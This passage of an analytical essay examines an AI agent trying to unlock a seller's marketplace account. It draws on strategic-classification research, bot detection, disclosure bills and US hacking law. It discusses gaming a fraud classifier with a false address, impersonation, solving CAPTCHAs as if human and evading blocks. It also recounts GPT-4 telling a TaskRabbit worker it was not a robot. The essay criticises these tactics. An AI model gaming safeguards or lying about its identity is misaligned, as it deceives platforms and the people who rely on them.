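Engineers may object that this is normal debugging. When a system fails and they can't see inside it, they change one thing at a time and check whether the failure goes away. This is a good way to find a cause, and usually better than guessing. If the marketplace won't explain the lock, the agent seems to have good reason to do the same.

A planned series of variations might well identify the cause faster than an appeal, and controlled variation isn't suspicious in itself. But an engineer who tests this way usually owns the system or has its owner's consent. The owner wants the cause found and can then repair the fault. Often the engineer works on a test copy, where strange inputs don't reach real customers' data.

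The seller's agent has none of these advantages. The marketplace has chosen not to reveal what triggers its locks, and the agent would be extracting that information anyway. The agent also could not repair the classifier if it found an error. It could report the error, but it could also use what it had learned to unlock the account.

The comparison works better when the other party invites experiments. A programmer whose request to a weather service fails can try different date formats, even though she doesn't own the service, because the provider publishes instructions and returns error messages to help her get it right. The same goes for the address form that rejects a comma. The way a service is set up can therefore imply consent to repeated attempts, although a login page guarded by a fraud system is unlikely to.

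The agent can still investigate freely on the seller's side, without querying the marketplace. It can compare the address on her account with the one on her bank statement, look through her inbox for a warning she missed, and check whether her identity document has expired. If these checks don't explain the lock, the agent can include the results in an appeal and ask the marketplace to run the remaining tests itself, since its engineers can see the reasons for the lock.

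## Correcting a wrong signal and gaming the classifier

Suppose the agent checks the seller's records and finds that her account still shows her old address and that she has overlooked an invoice for the marketplace's fees. The agent could correct both problems, or it could enter whatever address seems most likely to reopen the shop. Any of these steps might end the block, so whether a step works doesn't establish whether it is honest. Computer scientists call the study of such choices strategic classification, and their examples are mostly loans, exams and job applications.

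### A game between the platform and its users

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to pick pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

The game has four ingredients:

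- *x*, the features that the platform observes, such as an address or a payment record;
- *y*, the person's true status, which the platform wants to know but can't see (1 for legitimate, 0 for abusive);
- *h*, the decision rule, with *h*(*x*) = 1 for "allow" and 0 for "block";
- *c*(*x*, *x*′), what it costs the person to change *x* into *x*′.

The platform moves first and publishes its rule. Each person then picks the *x*′ with the highest value of

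*h*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′),

where the scale for costs makes being allowed worth 1. Someone whom the rule already allows changes nothing. Someone whom it blocks looks for the cheapest *x*′ that passes, and makes the change if it costs less than 1. If reopening the shop is worth £500 to the seller, she will spend anything up to £500 on changing her features.

The platform looks for a rule that still classifies correctly after everybody has responded to it. Hardt and colleagues tested this approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when people gamed only a little.

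Unlike the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the game of Hardt and colleagues can include the legitimate seller, because both sides gain when the platform lets a legitimate person in. But Hardt and colleagues judge each decision by what the person's original features deserved, so no change can make anyone more deserving, and the platform has no reason to welcome one. The game also assumes that people know the rule, whereas the seller has been told only "unusual activity". Later models, such as the one in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), allow for people who only partly understand the rule.

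Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" to mean gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules". Parents who report the 500 books in their attic are telling the truth, because the books are real. Checking whether the seller's agent has lied will therefore miss some gaming.

### Effort that changes the facts

Some people respond to a rule by developing the quality it is meant to measure. A student who wants a better grade can study, for example, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) object to calling that gaming in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* In their model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only the resulting features, such as test and homework scores, and has to choose a rule that encourages the valuable kind of effort.

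In their classroom example, a unit of effort adds 3 to the test if spent on cheating, or 3 to the homework if spent on copying. A unit of study adds 2 to both. To match one unit of study, a dishonest student needs two-thirds of a unit of cheating and two-thirds of a unit of copying, or 1⅓ units in all. The teacher can therefore weight the test and homework so that the student only studies. If cheating and copying each added 5 instead of 3, matching a unit of study would take only four-fifths of a unit of dishonest effort, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores would get the student to study full-time.

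A marketplace can use the same effect by checking a seller's address against independent records. A true address matches her bank statement, identity document and delivery records, while a false one may require another lie for each check. The more independent records the marketplace checks, the harder lying becomes relative to telling the truth.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn the distinction into a definition. A response to a rule is improvement if it causes a better *y*, and gaming if it changes the decision but leaves *y* as it was. For a whole population, they define

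improvement = average *y* after people respond − average *y* before.

Applying this takes causal knowledge. Suppose a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule improves the applicants. But if good programmers just tend to contribute more, the rule increases contributions without improving anyone's skill. Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for designing rules that cause improvement could also be used to discover which features cause which, so designing such rules is at least as hard as that notoriously hard problem.

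The same difficulty arises in the marketplace case. An address mismatch may be common among stolen accounts, but it doesn't cause theft, and removing it doesn't make the account holder more honest. To tell improvement from gaming, an agent would need to know what each signal is for, which the marketplace doesn't disclose.

### Correction, the missing case

An honest seller whom the marketplace has blocked by mistake already has the right *y*, so she doesn't need to become a better seller. Her record is wrong, and she needs a correction, which is a change that makes *x* more accurate.

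The usual two categories, improvement and gaming, don't account for correcting a wrong record. Under Miller and colleagues' definition, updating her address counts as gaming because it changes the decision without changing her true status. Recent work keeps the same two categories. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) describe improvement as raising both the observable features and the true attributes, and gaming as raising only the observable features. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), users can disclose their features as they are, fake them, or improve them and report truthfully, but they have no option to fix a record that was already wrong.

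To see why the missing case matters, suppose the marketplace blocks any account that scores 50 or more. An address mismatch adds 30 points and an unpaid invoice adds 25, so the seller scores 55. The address check would also accept one particular false address.

| What the agent does | New score | Address on file | What has changed besides the record | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates the outdated address | 25, allowed | True | Nothing; she moved months ago | Correction |
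| Pays the invoice | 30, allowed | Still outdated | She no longer owes the money | Improvement |
| Gives the false address | 25, allowed | False | Nothing | Gaming |

All three steps reopen the shop, but only the last is gaming. The true and false addresses produce the same score, and either takes a minute to type. The self-interested person in Hardt and colleagues' model would be indifferent between them, as would an agent trained only to get accounts reopened.

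Paying the invoice counts as improvement if *y* means "is safe to do business with", but not if it means "is not a fraudster", since the seller never was one. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), an overview of the field, treats paying off a debt as improvement because it makes a borrower more creditworthy as well as raising her score. The agent doesn't have to settle which meaning applies, because the seller owed the money and has paid it, and the record now shows that.

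An agent can tell whether a change corrects a wrong signal more easily than whether it improves a score. It can compare the address on the account with the one on the seller's bank statement without knowing how the marketplace uses either. The agent should both correct the address and pay the money the seller owes, even though one change would be enough, because it can't see the scores and she is obliged to do both anyway.

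Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, come closer to the seller's situation. They criticise the field for treating users as always trying to game the system, and they model people who want a correct decision rather than a favourable one. For an innocent seller, the correct decision is also the favourable one. But she could still lie to get it, because people in this model may choose any *x*′ that produces the right label, including one with a false address.

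Correcting errors selectively is a grey area. Suppose the account also understates the seller's monthly sales, and the true figure would add 10 points to her score. If an agent fixes only the errors that hurt her, each change is a correction, but the selection comes close to gaming. In this case, correcting the sales figure too would do her little harm. With the true address and sales figure, she would score 55 − 30 + 10 = 35 even before paying the invoice, which is still well below the threshold of 50.

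### Advice for people whom a model has refused

Research on algorithmic recourse takes the perspective of the person a model has refused. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs she controls, such as her debts but not her age. Their software lists the smallest sets of changes that would turn a refusal into an approval. For one person refused credit, the list included raising the latest card payment from $0 to $790.

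Some models give people no way to change the outcome. One credit model rejected certain people whatever they did, because it used whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest using recent defaults instead, since a default stops being recent with time. If the seller's account is locked because of something she can't change, no honest change to the account will unlock it, and her agent can only ask the marketplace to reconsider.

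A change can get a borrower approved without being honest. For a typical 28-year-old, the software's suggestions included going from 11 open credit lines and loans to 12, which is little evidence that someone can repay. Ustun and colleagues warn that such advice can hurt a borrower who gets the loan and then defaults, and they propose keeping only the changes that are also likely to improve the true outcome. Avasarala (2026) writes in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* that most methods still don't check for this, and gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a score.

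*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) comes closest to covering the correction of a wrong signal. It proposes that companies explain a decision by saying what would have changed it. For example, a loan applicant with a recorded income of £30,000 is told that she would have got the loan with £45,000. She can use this to understand the decision, to earn more and apply again, or to contest the decision if the £30,000 figure was wrong. The seller is in the same position as an applicant whose income was recorded wrongly.

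The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. But Wachter and colleagues (2017) read the regulation as not requiring a company to say which data influenced a decision, so a person may have to check tens of thousands of items to find the one that matters. If the marketplace gave the seller's agent a one-sentence explanation, such as "your address does not match your bank's", the agent would not have to search for the error and would lose its best excuse for experimenting.

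Fraudsters would see the same sentence and could respond with a better lie. Wachter and colleagues think a limited number of such explanations reveals little that helps people game a system. That seems optimistic for organised fraud, where fraudsters can pool explanations from many accounts. The marketplace could still ask for proof of the new address, though.

### Honest users pay for other people's gaming

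If the seller is innocent, a false address may look like a victimless shortcut to the right result. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, give a reason to doubt it. When a platform expects gaming, it demands stronger evidence of legitimacy, and honest people have to meet the higher standard too. They call the resulting cost the social burden:

social burden = average over people with *y* = 1 of the cheapest change that gets them allowed.

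Suppose three honest sellers have risk scores of 20, 41 and 55, and lowering a score costs £1 a point. If the marketplace blocks sellers with scores of 50 or more, only the third has to pay, spending £6 to reach 49. The average cost is £2 per seller. If the marketplace responds to gaming by lowering the threshold to 40, the second seller pays £2 and the third pays £16, so the average cost to these honest sellers triples to £6.

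Milli and colleagues prove that this result holds generally in their model. A platform that wants to be more accurate against people who game the classifier has to become stricter than it would otherwise be, and every such gain in accuracy raises the social burden. The proof assumes the available signals are fixed, so a platform that found a better signal might escape the trade-off.

The burden also falls unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the cut-off therefore widened the gap between what the two groups had to do to qualify. This analysis relied on an assumption about how hard it is to raise a score, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

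A similar gap opens when one group can change its features more easily than another. Agents could create such a gap if they make gaming almost effortless for their users and platforms tighten their rules in response. Sellers without an agent would then have to meet the stricter rules by hand.

Honest people already adapt to imperfect classifiers. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, note that some writers rework text they wrote themselves so that detectors won't flag it as AI-generated.

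### Would the step still work if the platform knew?

One way to separate these cases is a full-disclosure criterion, under which a step is legitimate if it would still work after someone told the platform exactly what the agent did and why. This criterion is a proposal rather than an established standard.

The test classifies the seller's three options correctly. Telling the marketplace "She moved in March, so we updated her address" or "She had forgotten the invoice and has now paid it" would give it no reason to lock the account again. Telling it "We entered this address because your system seemed likely to accept it" would get the account locked again at once.

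The criterion also covers gaming that involves no lie. The parents with 500 books would lose their advantage if the school learned they had bought the books last week for the application. The criterion works because a step that would fail if disclosed succeeds only while the platform doesn't recognise what it is dealing with, which is close to the definition of evasion.

The test applies even if nobody makes the disclosure. It would be absurd for the agent to report correcting a misspelt street name, and the correction passes because the marketplace wouldn't mind. The seller may also have a private reason for silence, such as having moved to get away from a violent partner. The marketplace would still accept the new address if it knew why she had moved, so she can keep the reason to herself.

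The test is harder to apply when a platform rejects all agents. Suppose the marketplace would accept the new address from the seller but discards anything an agent submits. It would refuse the update if it knew an agent was involved, so a true correction would fail the test. The test works better here if the agent applies it separately to the content of the change and to how the change is submitted. The new address passes but submission by an agent doesn't, so the seller should enter the address herself. Whether an agent may conceal its involvement is a separate question.

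Discrimination is a harder case for the criterion. Suppose the marketplace's classifier penalises foreign-sounding names, and the seller switches to an English name that she also uses in daily life. If a prejudiced marketplace would lock her out again on learning why, she is in the wrong under the criterion, which doesn't fault the marketplace for its prejudice. Many people would take her side. Miller and colleagues cite an argument by Burrell and others that people can be entitled to some control over a decision about them, whether or not how they exercise it counts as gaming.

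It seems better to use the criterion only to identify steps that depend on the platform's ignorance. Such dependence is strong evidence of evasion, but whether a person may ever evade an unjust rule needs a separate argument. If the criterion instead imagined a fair platform in place of the real one, the agent would have to decide what a fair platform would do, usually on its principal's word, and a fraudster can claim discrimination as easily as anyone.

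The criterion can also be too lenient, because it considers only whether the platform would object. A marketplace that profits from fake reviews might not care that a seller had bought some, but her customers would.

The agent must guess how the marketplace would react, and an agent rewarded for reopening accounts may guess too optimistically. When it is unsure, it can disclose the facts instead. A short note in the appeal, saying that the seller has moved, the address is now correct and she has paid the invoice, lets the marketplace decide for itself.

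## Hiding that an agent is acting

The note in the seller's appeal can be true in every detail and still leave out that a program wrote it. How much this matters depends on what the agent does to keep the marketplace from finding out. It might not mention that it is an agent, hide this when the marketplace asks, or pretend to be someone other than the seller. People could call any of these disguise, but they mislead different people about different things.

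### Silence, concealment and impersonation

Suppose the agent opens the marketplace's help page in an ordinary browser. The browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. The string correctly names the browser but doesn't show who is choosing the clicks. Someone at the marketplace who reads the traffic log might assume a human read the page, but the marketplace never asked, and it shows the page to everyone. This is at most a very mild deception.

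An agent that doesn't identify itself is more misleading once a site's operator has told agents to do so, because the operator will then reasonably assume that a visitor who doesn't identify as an agent is human. Amazon complained that a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI search company, did not identify itself.

Suppose a support worker asks in the chat window, "Am I speaking to the account holder?" An agent that answers "yes" is lying. She may be asking to decide whether to share account details, so the lie can do harm even if the agent means well. The agent can avoid lying by saying that it is an assistant writing for the account holder, or by declining to answer.

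In the last of the seller's six options, she pretends to be a different person by returning under an identity that the platform will not connect with her. This deceives the marketplace about who is responsible for the account, so it doesn't know whose history to check, who owes the fees or that it has already locked this person out. It also deceives her buyers and may harm anyone whose name she uses. None of this requires AI, since the seller could open an account in her cousin's name by hand. An agent could also do it for her while openly declaring that it was an agent.

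An agent can write an appeal in the seller's own name as long as the seller has approved the text. It can write "I moved in March," for example, just as a secretary can draft a letter for her employer to sign. The secretary impersonates nobody, because the employer stands behind the letter.

### What a CAPTCHA asks

Websites often use CAPTCHAs, tests meant to tell humans from programs. Whether passing one means claiming that a human is present depends partly on the type. An agent that ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot" makes that claim explicitly. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* also describes "frictionless" CAPTCHAs, which assess visitors by their browser and behaviour without asking them to do anything. An agent that passes one of these while behaving as it normally does hasn't claimed that a human is present.

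Picture puzzles are harder to classify, because solving one arguably shows only that the visitor can solve picture puzzles. But people can make claims without words, for example by nodding or by joining a queue marked "residents only". A site's operator uses the puzzle to let humans in and keep programs out, and will take a correct solution as a sign that the visitor is human. An agent that knows this and solves the puzzle anyway is therefore falsely claiming to be human.

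Some sites instead use a proof-of-work test, which requires the visitor's browser to complete a calculation before the page opens. This takes little computing power for one visitor but a lot for a crawler that requests pages in bulk. Passing the test doesn't involve claiming to be human, so an agent whose browser does the calculation has met the site's terms honestly.

A CAPTCHA is meant to check whether a person is operating the browser now, so an agent can't truthfully tick "I'm not a robot" on the grounds that the seller who delegated the task is human. Similarly, she couldn't send a friend to take her driving test. An agent can still make many other statements for her, such as "My address is 14 Mill Lane", which is just as true when the agent types it.

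The site's operator may care only about bulk abuse and have no objection to one delegated login. The agent can't tell, but it can easily avoid the problem by asking the seller to solve the CAPTCHA herself, as some developers already have their agents do. Her solving it doesn't cover everything the agent might do afterward. If the agent then takes over and sends two hundred forms, they come from a program even though a human passed the check.

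The best-known case of a model lying about being an AI dates from 2023. In a safety test before OpenAI released GPT-4, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model said that it wasn't and that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI published the exchange in GPT-4's system card, the safety report released with the model. Researchers had set up the task and helped the model with it, so the episode is weak evidence of how often agents lie. The lie misled the worker about who was asking for help. Submitting a correct solution would have been a separate deception, because it would have misled the website about who was visiting.

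### Why platforms want agents to identify themselves

Brown (2026) points out in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that a publisher receiving millions of automated requests may have no easy way to tell whether they come from a search engine, an AI company, a data reseller or a researcher. The publisher may want to treat these visitors differently, for instance by blocking crawlers that collect training data but allowing agents that carry out tasks for customers. If none of them identify themselves, the simplest policy is to block everything that looks automated.

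Disclosure could also help the seller. Meta's security system suspended the No Kings account after a Claude tool set off an alarm. If Meta had known that an agent was acting, and for whom, it might have judged the same activity by a different standard.

A user-agent string is only a claim, so a site that relies on it has to trust the sender. Web Bot Auth, an emerging method, provides better evidence. The company running the agent signs part of each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. Someone without the secret key can't produce a valid signature. Cloudflare has a similar scheme called Signed Agents, which lets platforms route or rate-limit agents as a separate class of visitor.

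These schemes are voluntary. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, May 2026) reported that bot-detection companies had begun to adopt Web Bot Auth but that not all browsing agents identify themselves. A missing signature therefore doesn't show that the visitor is human. A valid signature identifies the company behind the agent, but the marketplace would still need to know whether the seller had authorized the agent and whether what it submitted was true.

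### How often detectors get it wrong

Platforms have to detect agents that don't declare themselves. Most evidence on how well they can do this comes from laboratory studies, and the results depend heavily on whether the detector was designed to detect agents.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to sort visits into the usual two classes, human and bot, and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. One detector classified every session as a bot, but the other three classified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third class and included agent sessions in the training data, none of the three types of detector they tried missed an agent. These detectors misclassified 0.7% to 1.5% of human sessions, always as ordinary bots.

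Commercial bot detection may lag behind researchers' methods. Wang and colleagues had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in forums on a test website. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents, while the researchers' classifier, which also considered how visitors behaved on the page, caught all of them. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* likewise found that all six agents it tested were distinguishable from humans, and that tools meant to hide an agent often made it more conspicuous.

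How often detectors wrongly flag humans is harder to estimate because the studies include fewer people. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), four detectors classified every human session correctly and never mistook an agent for a human, though one mistook 7 of 216 agent sessions for bots. But there were only 24 human sessions, and a detector that wrongly flagged one human in ten would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 24 right. Choudhary and colleagues had far more human data, but it came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent did ten other kinds of task. Removing the features most closely tied to the task did not change how well they detected agents, which is reassuring, but the test was still narrow because it used only one model and one type of browser software.

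As with account blocks, even a low error rate can affect many people when most visitors are human. If 2,000 of a site's 100,000 visits come from agents, a detector that mistakes 1% of humans for agents will flag 980 human visits. Platforms would therefore benefit from voluntary disclosure even if their detectors performed as well as those in the laboratory.

### The case against compulsory disclosure

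One objection is that a browser acts for its user and does not have to tell the website how she uses it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, joined Mozilla and three other organisations in supporting Perplexity against Amazon in court. The case is about an anti-hacking law, but the description of Perplexity's Comet browser in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) also bears on disclosure. Comet combines an ordinary browser, an assistant that runs inside it and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. According to the brief, only the browser contacts Amazon, from the user's own computer.

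That may settle which machine sends the request, but site operators who ask about agents usually want to know who is making the choices. An assistant that picks the product and clicks "buy" does much more than a browser normally does, wherever it runs.

The worry about competition seems stronger. EFF warns against giving companies like Amazon "veto power" over how the public uses their websites. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and can turn rival assistants away for commercial reasons once they have to identify themselves. The seller could run into the same problem if her agent also compared the fees of competing marketplaces.

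Some research also depends on the researcher not disclosing it. Brown's example is a researcher who sends automated requests from different places to test whether a company charges people different prices. If every request names the researcher and the purpose of the study, the company can change its prices for those requests. Re:Create, a coalition that opposes the proposed disclosure laws, makes the same argument on behalf of journalists who investigate algorithmic discrimination.

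These are good reasons for letting visitors to public pages remain silent. They apply less well to the seller's agent, which acts inside an account whose owner the marketplace already knows, so she loses no anonymity by disclosing it. They are also weaker as reasons for lying, because a browser that doesn't have to announce an agent can still be obliged to answer truthfully, or at least not falsely, when the site asks.

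### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act and other disclosure laws

The US Congress is considering a disclosure rule for bots. The House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (H.R. 9915, 2026) defines a bot broadly, as any software that visits a website or another online source or collects material from it. Its examples include AI agents, "clients" and "user agents", and engineers also use the last two terms for ordinary browsers. The bill defines a stealth bot as one that interacts with a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose, including what it will do with the page's content.

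The bill forbids deploying or directing a stealth bot in a way reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation. It also forbids intentionally disguising a bot as a human when the bot is used with generative AI, whether or not this is likely to harm the site.

Under the first prohibition, the seller's agent may not stay silent about being a bot if a burden is also likely. One visit to a help page would hardly qualify, though "commercial" burden is vague enough that a site might argue it includes lost advertising. The second prohibition covers an agent that passes itself off as human. Neither prohibits impersonating a different person as such, but an agent that openly declared itself a bot and gave the cousin's name might still violate other laws.

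The bill lists no exceptions, so only the conditions built into its two prohibitions protect journalists, researchers, security testers and people with personal agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and states could also sue. But the bill gives the FTC no new power to issue regulations, which leaves open what form the disclosure should take.

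Three members introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. According to Brown, the referral was still the last recorded action two months later. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version on November 18, as Targeted News Service reported. The same day, the News/Media Alliance announced that 131 organisations supported the bill, in *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, Daly and Noble (2026) acknowledge that aggressive crawlers can take websites offline, but argue that the bill misses the bad bots and hurts everyone else.

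New York's legislature passed a narrower bill, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, on June 5, 2026. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, doubt that a user-agent string can hold all the information the bill requires, and note that it lets news organisations use subpoenas to identify suspected violators without first filing a lawsuit. EFF and other civil society groups asked the governor not to sign the bill, arguing that it would in effect end anonymous automated access to the open web.

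A 2018 California law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a communication, if the aim is to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it.

| | Where it applies | What it forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9915 | Any website or online service | Undisclosed bots likely to burden a site; disguising a bot as human in connection with generative AI | In a House committee; Senate version introduced in November 2026 |
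| New York's bill | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in the state | Undisclosed crawlers that burden a news source or cause it economic harm | Still awaiting the governor's signature on October 13, 2026 |
| California's 2018 law | Online communication with people in California | Deceptive use of an undisclosed bot to bring about a sale or influence a vote | In force since July 2019 |

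California's law targets deception of the person on the other end, while the two newer bills mainly protect whoever runs the site. California's law probably wouldn't apply to an agent that lied to a support worker to get an account reopened, because the agent wouldn't be seeking a sale or a vote. H.R. 9915 might apply, because its second prohibition depends on posing as a human, whatever the bot's purpose.

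### Disguise without evasion, and evasion without disguise

An agent can disguise itself without evading anything. EFF's brief cites a field experiment on racial discrimination in which researchers wrote to Airbnb hosts as invented guests, to see whether the guests' names affected the replies. The researchers deceived the hosts, and people may disagree about whether the results justified it. But they didn't use the false names to get anything that Airbnb's anti-abuse system had refused them, so this was not evasion. The same would be true if an agent ran the experiment.

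Disguise isn't sufficient for evasion, and it isn't necessary either. Suppose the seller's agent signs every request, announces that it is an AI system acting for her, and then enters the false address that seems most likely to unlock the account. The marketplace knows that it is dealing with an AI agent and whom the agent represents, but the agent has still evaded its check.

Disguise is evasion when it hides the fact that led the platform to refuse, and so gets the agent what the platform refused. If the marketplace has locked out this particular seller, returning in her cousin's name is evasion, but not mentioning that an agent typed her appeal isn't. If the marketplace allows the seller but refuses all agents, an agent that poses as her to get in is evading the refusal, even if everything else it submits is true.

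The seller's agent doesn't know which of these situations it is in. "Unusual activity" could refer to her old address or to the agent's own visits. If it refers to the visits, hiding the agent would conceal what the marketplace objected to. The appeal should therefore say that the seller uses an agent and describe what it has been doing on her account, which may also explain the lock.

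## Unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

An appeal that openly mentions the agent lets the marketplace decide whether to accept it. If the marketplace refuses and the agent carries on, someone may be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking. The act forbids accessing a computer without authorization. It dates from the 1980s, and companies have since used it against competitors, firms that collect data from websites and, most recently, the maker of an AI agent.

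### What the Act forbids

The part of the Act that matters most to the seller applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Protected computers include any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically every website an agent might visit. The information doesn't have to be secret or valuable, so looking at an order history counts as obtaining information.

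Companies can also sue under the Act. As Judge Milan Smith explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a company that does so has to prove that:

- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer;
- the defendant had no authorization, or exceeded it;
- the defendant obtained information as a result;
- the computer was a protected one;
- the loss to one or more persons came to at least $5,000 within a year.

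A stranger who logs in with a stolen password has no authorization. Someone exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information that is off limits to them, as when a clerk who is allowed to open only the sales folder also opens the payroll folder.

The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Proving this could be difficult if the marketplace told the seller only that it had noticed "unusual activity".

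Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, such as staff time. In the Amazon case, the trial court counted the hours employees spent building tools to detect and block Perplexity's browser. One locked-out user would rarely cause the $5,000 minimum loss, but that minimum applies to civil claims and not to the basic crime. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the motive was private financial gain, as it could be for a seller trying to reopen her shop.

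### Gates up or down

For years, courts disagreed about whether people exceed their authorization by using a computer for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. He had a valid login, but the rules allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to obtain that information, whatever his reason.

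The Court described the question as whether the gates are up or down. A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and once inside, either can or cannot enter a particular part of it. If the gate is up, entering with a bad motive is not a crime. The majority feared that the government's broader reading would criminalise ordinary behaviour, such as using a pseudonym on Facebook.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate must be technical, like a password, or whether a contract term or written policy is enough. Suppose the marketplace's terms prohibit AI agents but its system accepts them. If only technology can close a gate, the seller's agent passes through an open one whenever it logs in, but if a contract can also close it, every login might violate the Act.

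The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has ruled that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow that ruling. A platform may still sue for breach of contract, a separate claim with much lighter consequences for the user.

The seller's lock is more than a contract term, because the system stops her from using the account. But the Court's image of a gate gives little guidance about someone who used to have access, loses it without much explanation, and finds another way in.

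### Returning after a refusal

In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), 3Taps copied classified ads that anyone could read on Craigslist's website. Craigslist sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses, but 3Taps hid its identity and kept copying. A federal trial judge in California refused to dismiss Craigslist's claim under the Act. He reasoned that the owner of a public website can withdraw permission from a particular visitor, and that the letter and the block together had made the withdrawal clear. The parties later settled, so no court reached a final judgment on the claim.

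*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is closer to the seller's situation because users had given someone else access to their accounts. Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. For a promotion, it used its members' Facebook accounts, with their agreement, to send invitations to their friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its network address, but Power got around the block.

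The Ninth Circuit accepted that Power could at first have reasonably thought its members' consent was enough, but held that after the letter Power also needed Facebook's permission. The judges compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to her safe-deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank throws him out, still having the key doesn't entitle him to return.

The judges also noted that getting around a block on a network address would not, by itself, be unauthorized use, because a blocked person may not realise that anyone meant to exclude them, or may think a flatmate who shares the connection caused the block. The letter therefore mattered more than the technical block, and a platform that blocks people without telling them why has a weaker claim than one that clearly tells them to leave.

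In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the same court held that people whose permission has been revoked can't regain it by borrowing someone else's valid login. An executive-search firm had cancelled David Nosal's access after he left, and former colleagues who were helping him start a competing business used his old assistant's login. She still worked there and had let them use it, but the court held that only the firm could give permission. A dissenting judge warned that this reasoning could make ordinary password sharing a crime. Under the ruling, the seller's cousin can't let her back into the marketplace by lending her a login.

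This may not apply to pages that anyone can view. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, much as Craigslist had. The court still thought that "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to a page people can view without permission, because there is no permission to revoke.

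The hiQ ruling came early in the case, and hiQ later lost on other grounds, but the ruling's reasoning undermines most of 3Taps in the Ninth Circuit. It also makes the first of the seller's six options safe under the Act. Her agent may read the public help pages on locked accounts even while the marketplace bars her from her account.

### Kerr's authentication test

*Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), an article by the law professor Orin Kerr that the judges in hiQ cited, offers a theory that explains many of these results. Kerr starts with trespass on land. People know, mostly without written rules, that they may walk into a shop during opening hours but may not climb down its chimney. They know this from the kind of place, the way of entering and the circumstances. Kerr argues that courts have to work out similar norms for computers.

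Kerr regards the web as open by default, since a web server normally sends its pages to anyone who requests them. An owner who wants to keep people out has to require authentication, such as a password, to check who the visitor is. Kerr considers bypassing that check trespass. In his view, terms of use, IP address blocks and CAPTCHAs make access slower or less convenient, but they don't make a site closed to the public.

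*Van Buren* gives this view some support, since another footnote in the decision connects the gates test to authentication, or whether a person's credentials get them past a computer's access gate. The view also gives people a rule they can understand in advance, and because the penalty is prison, that matters more.

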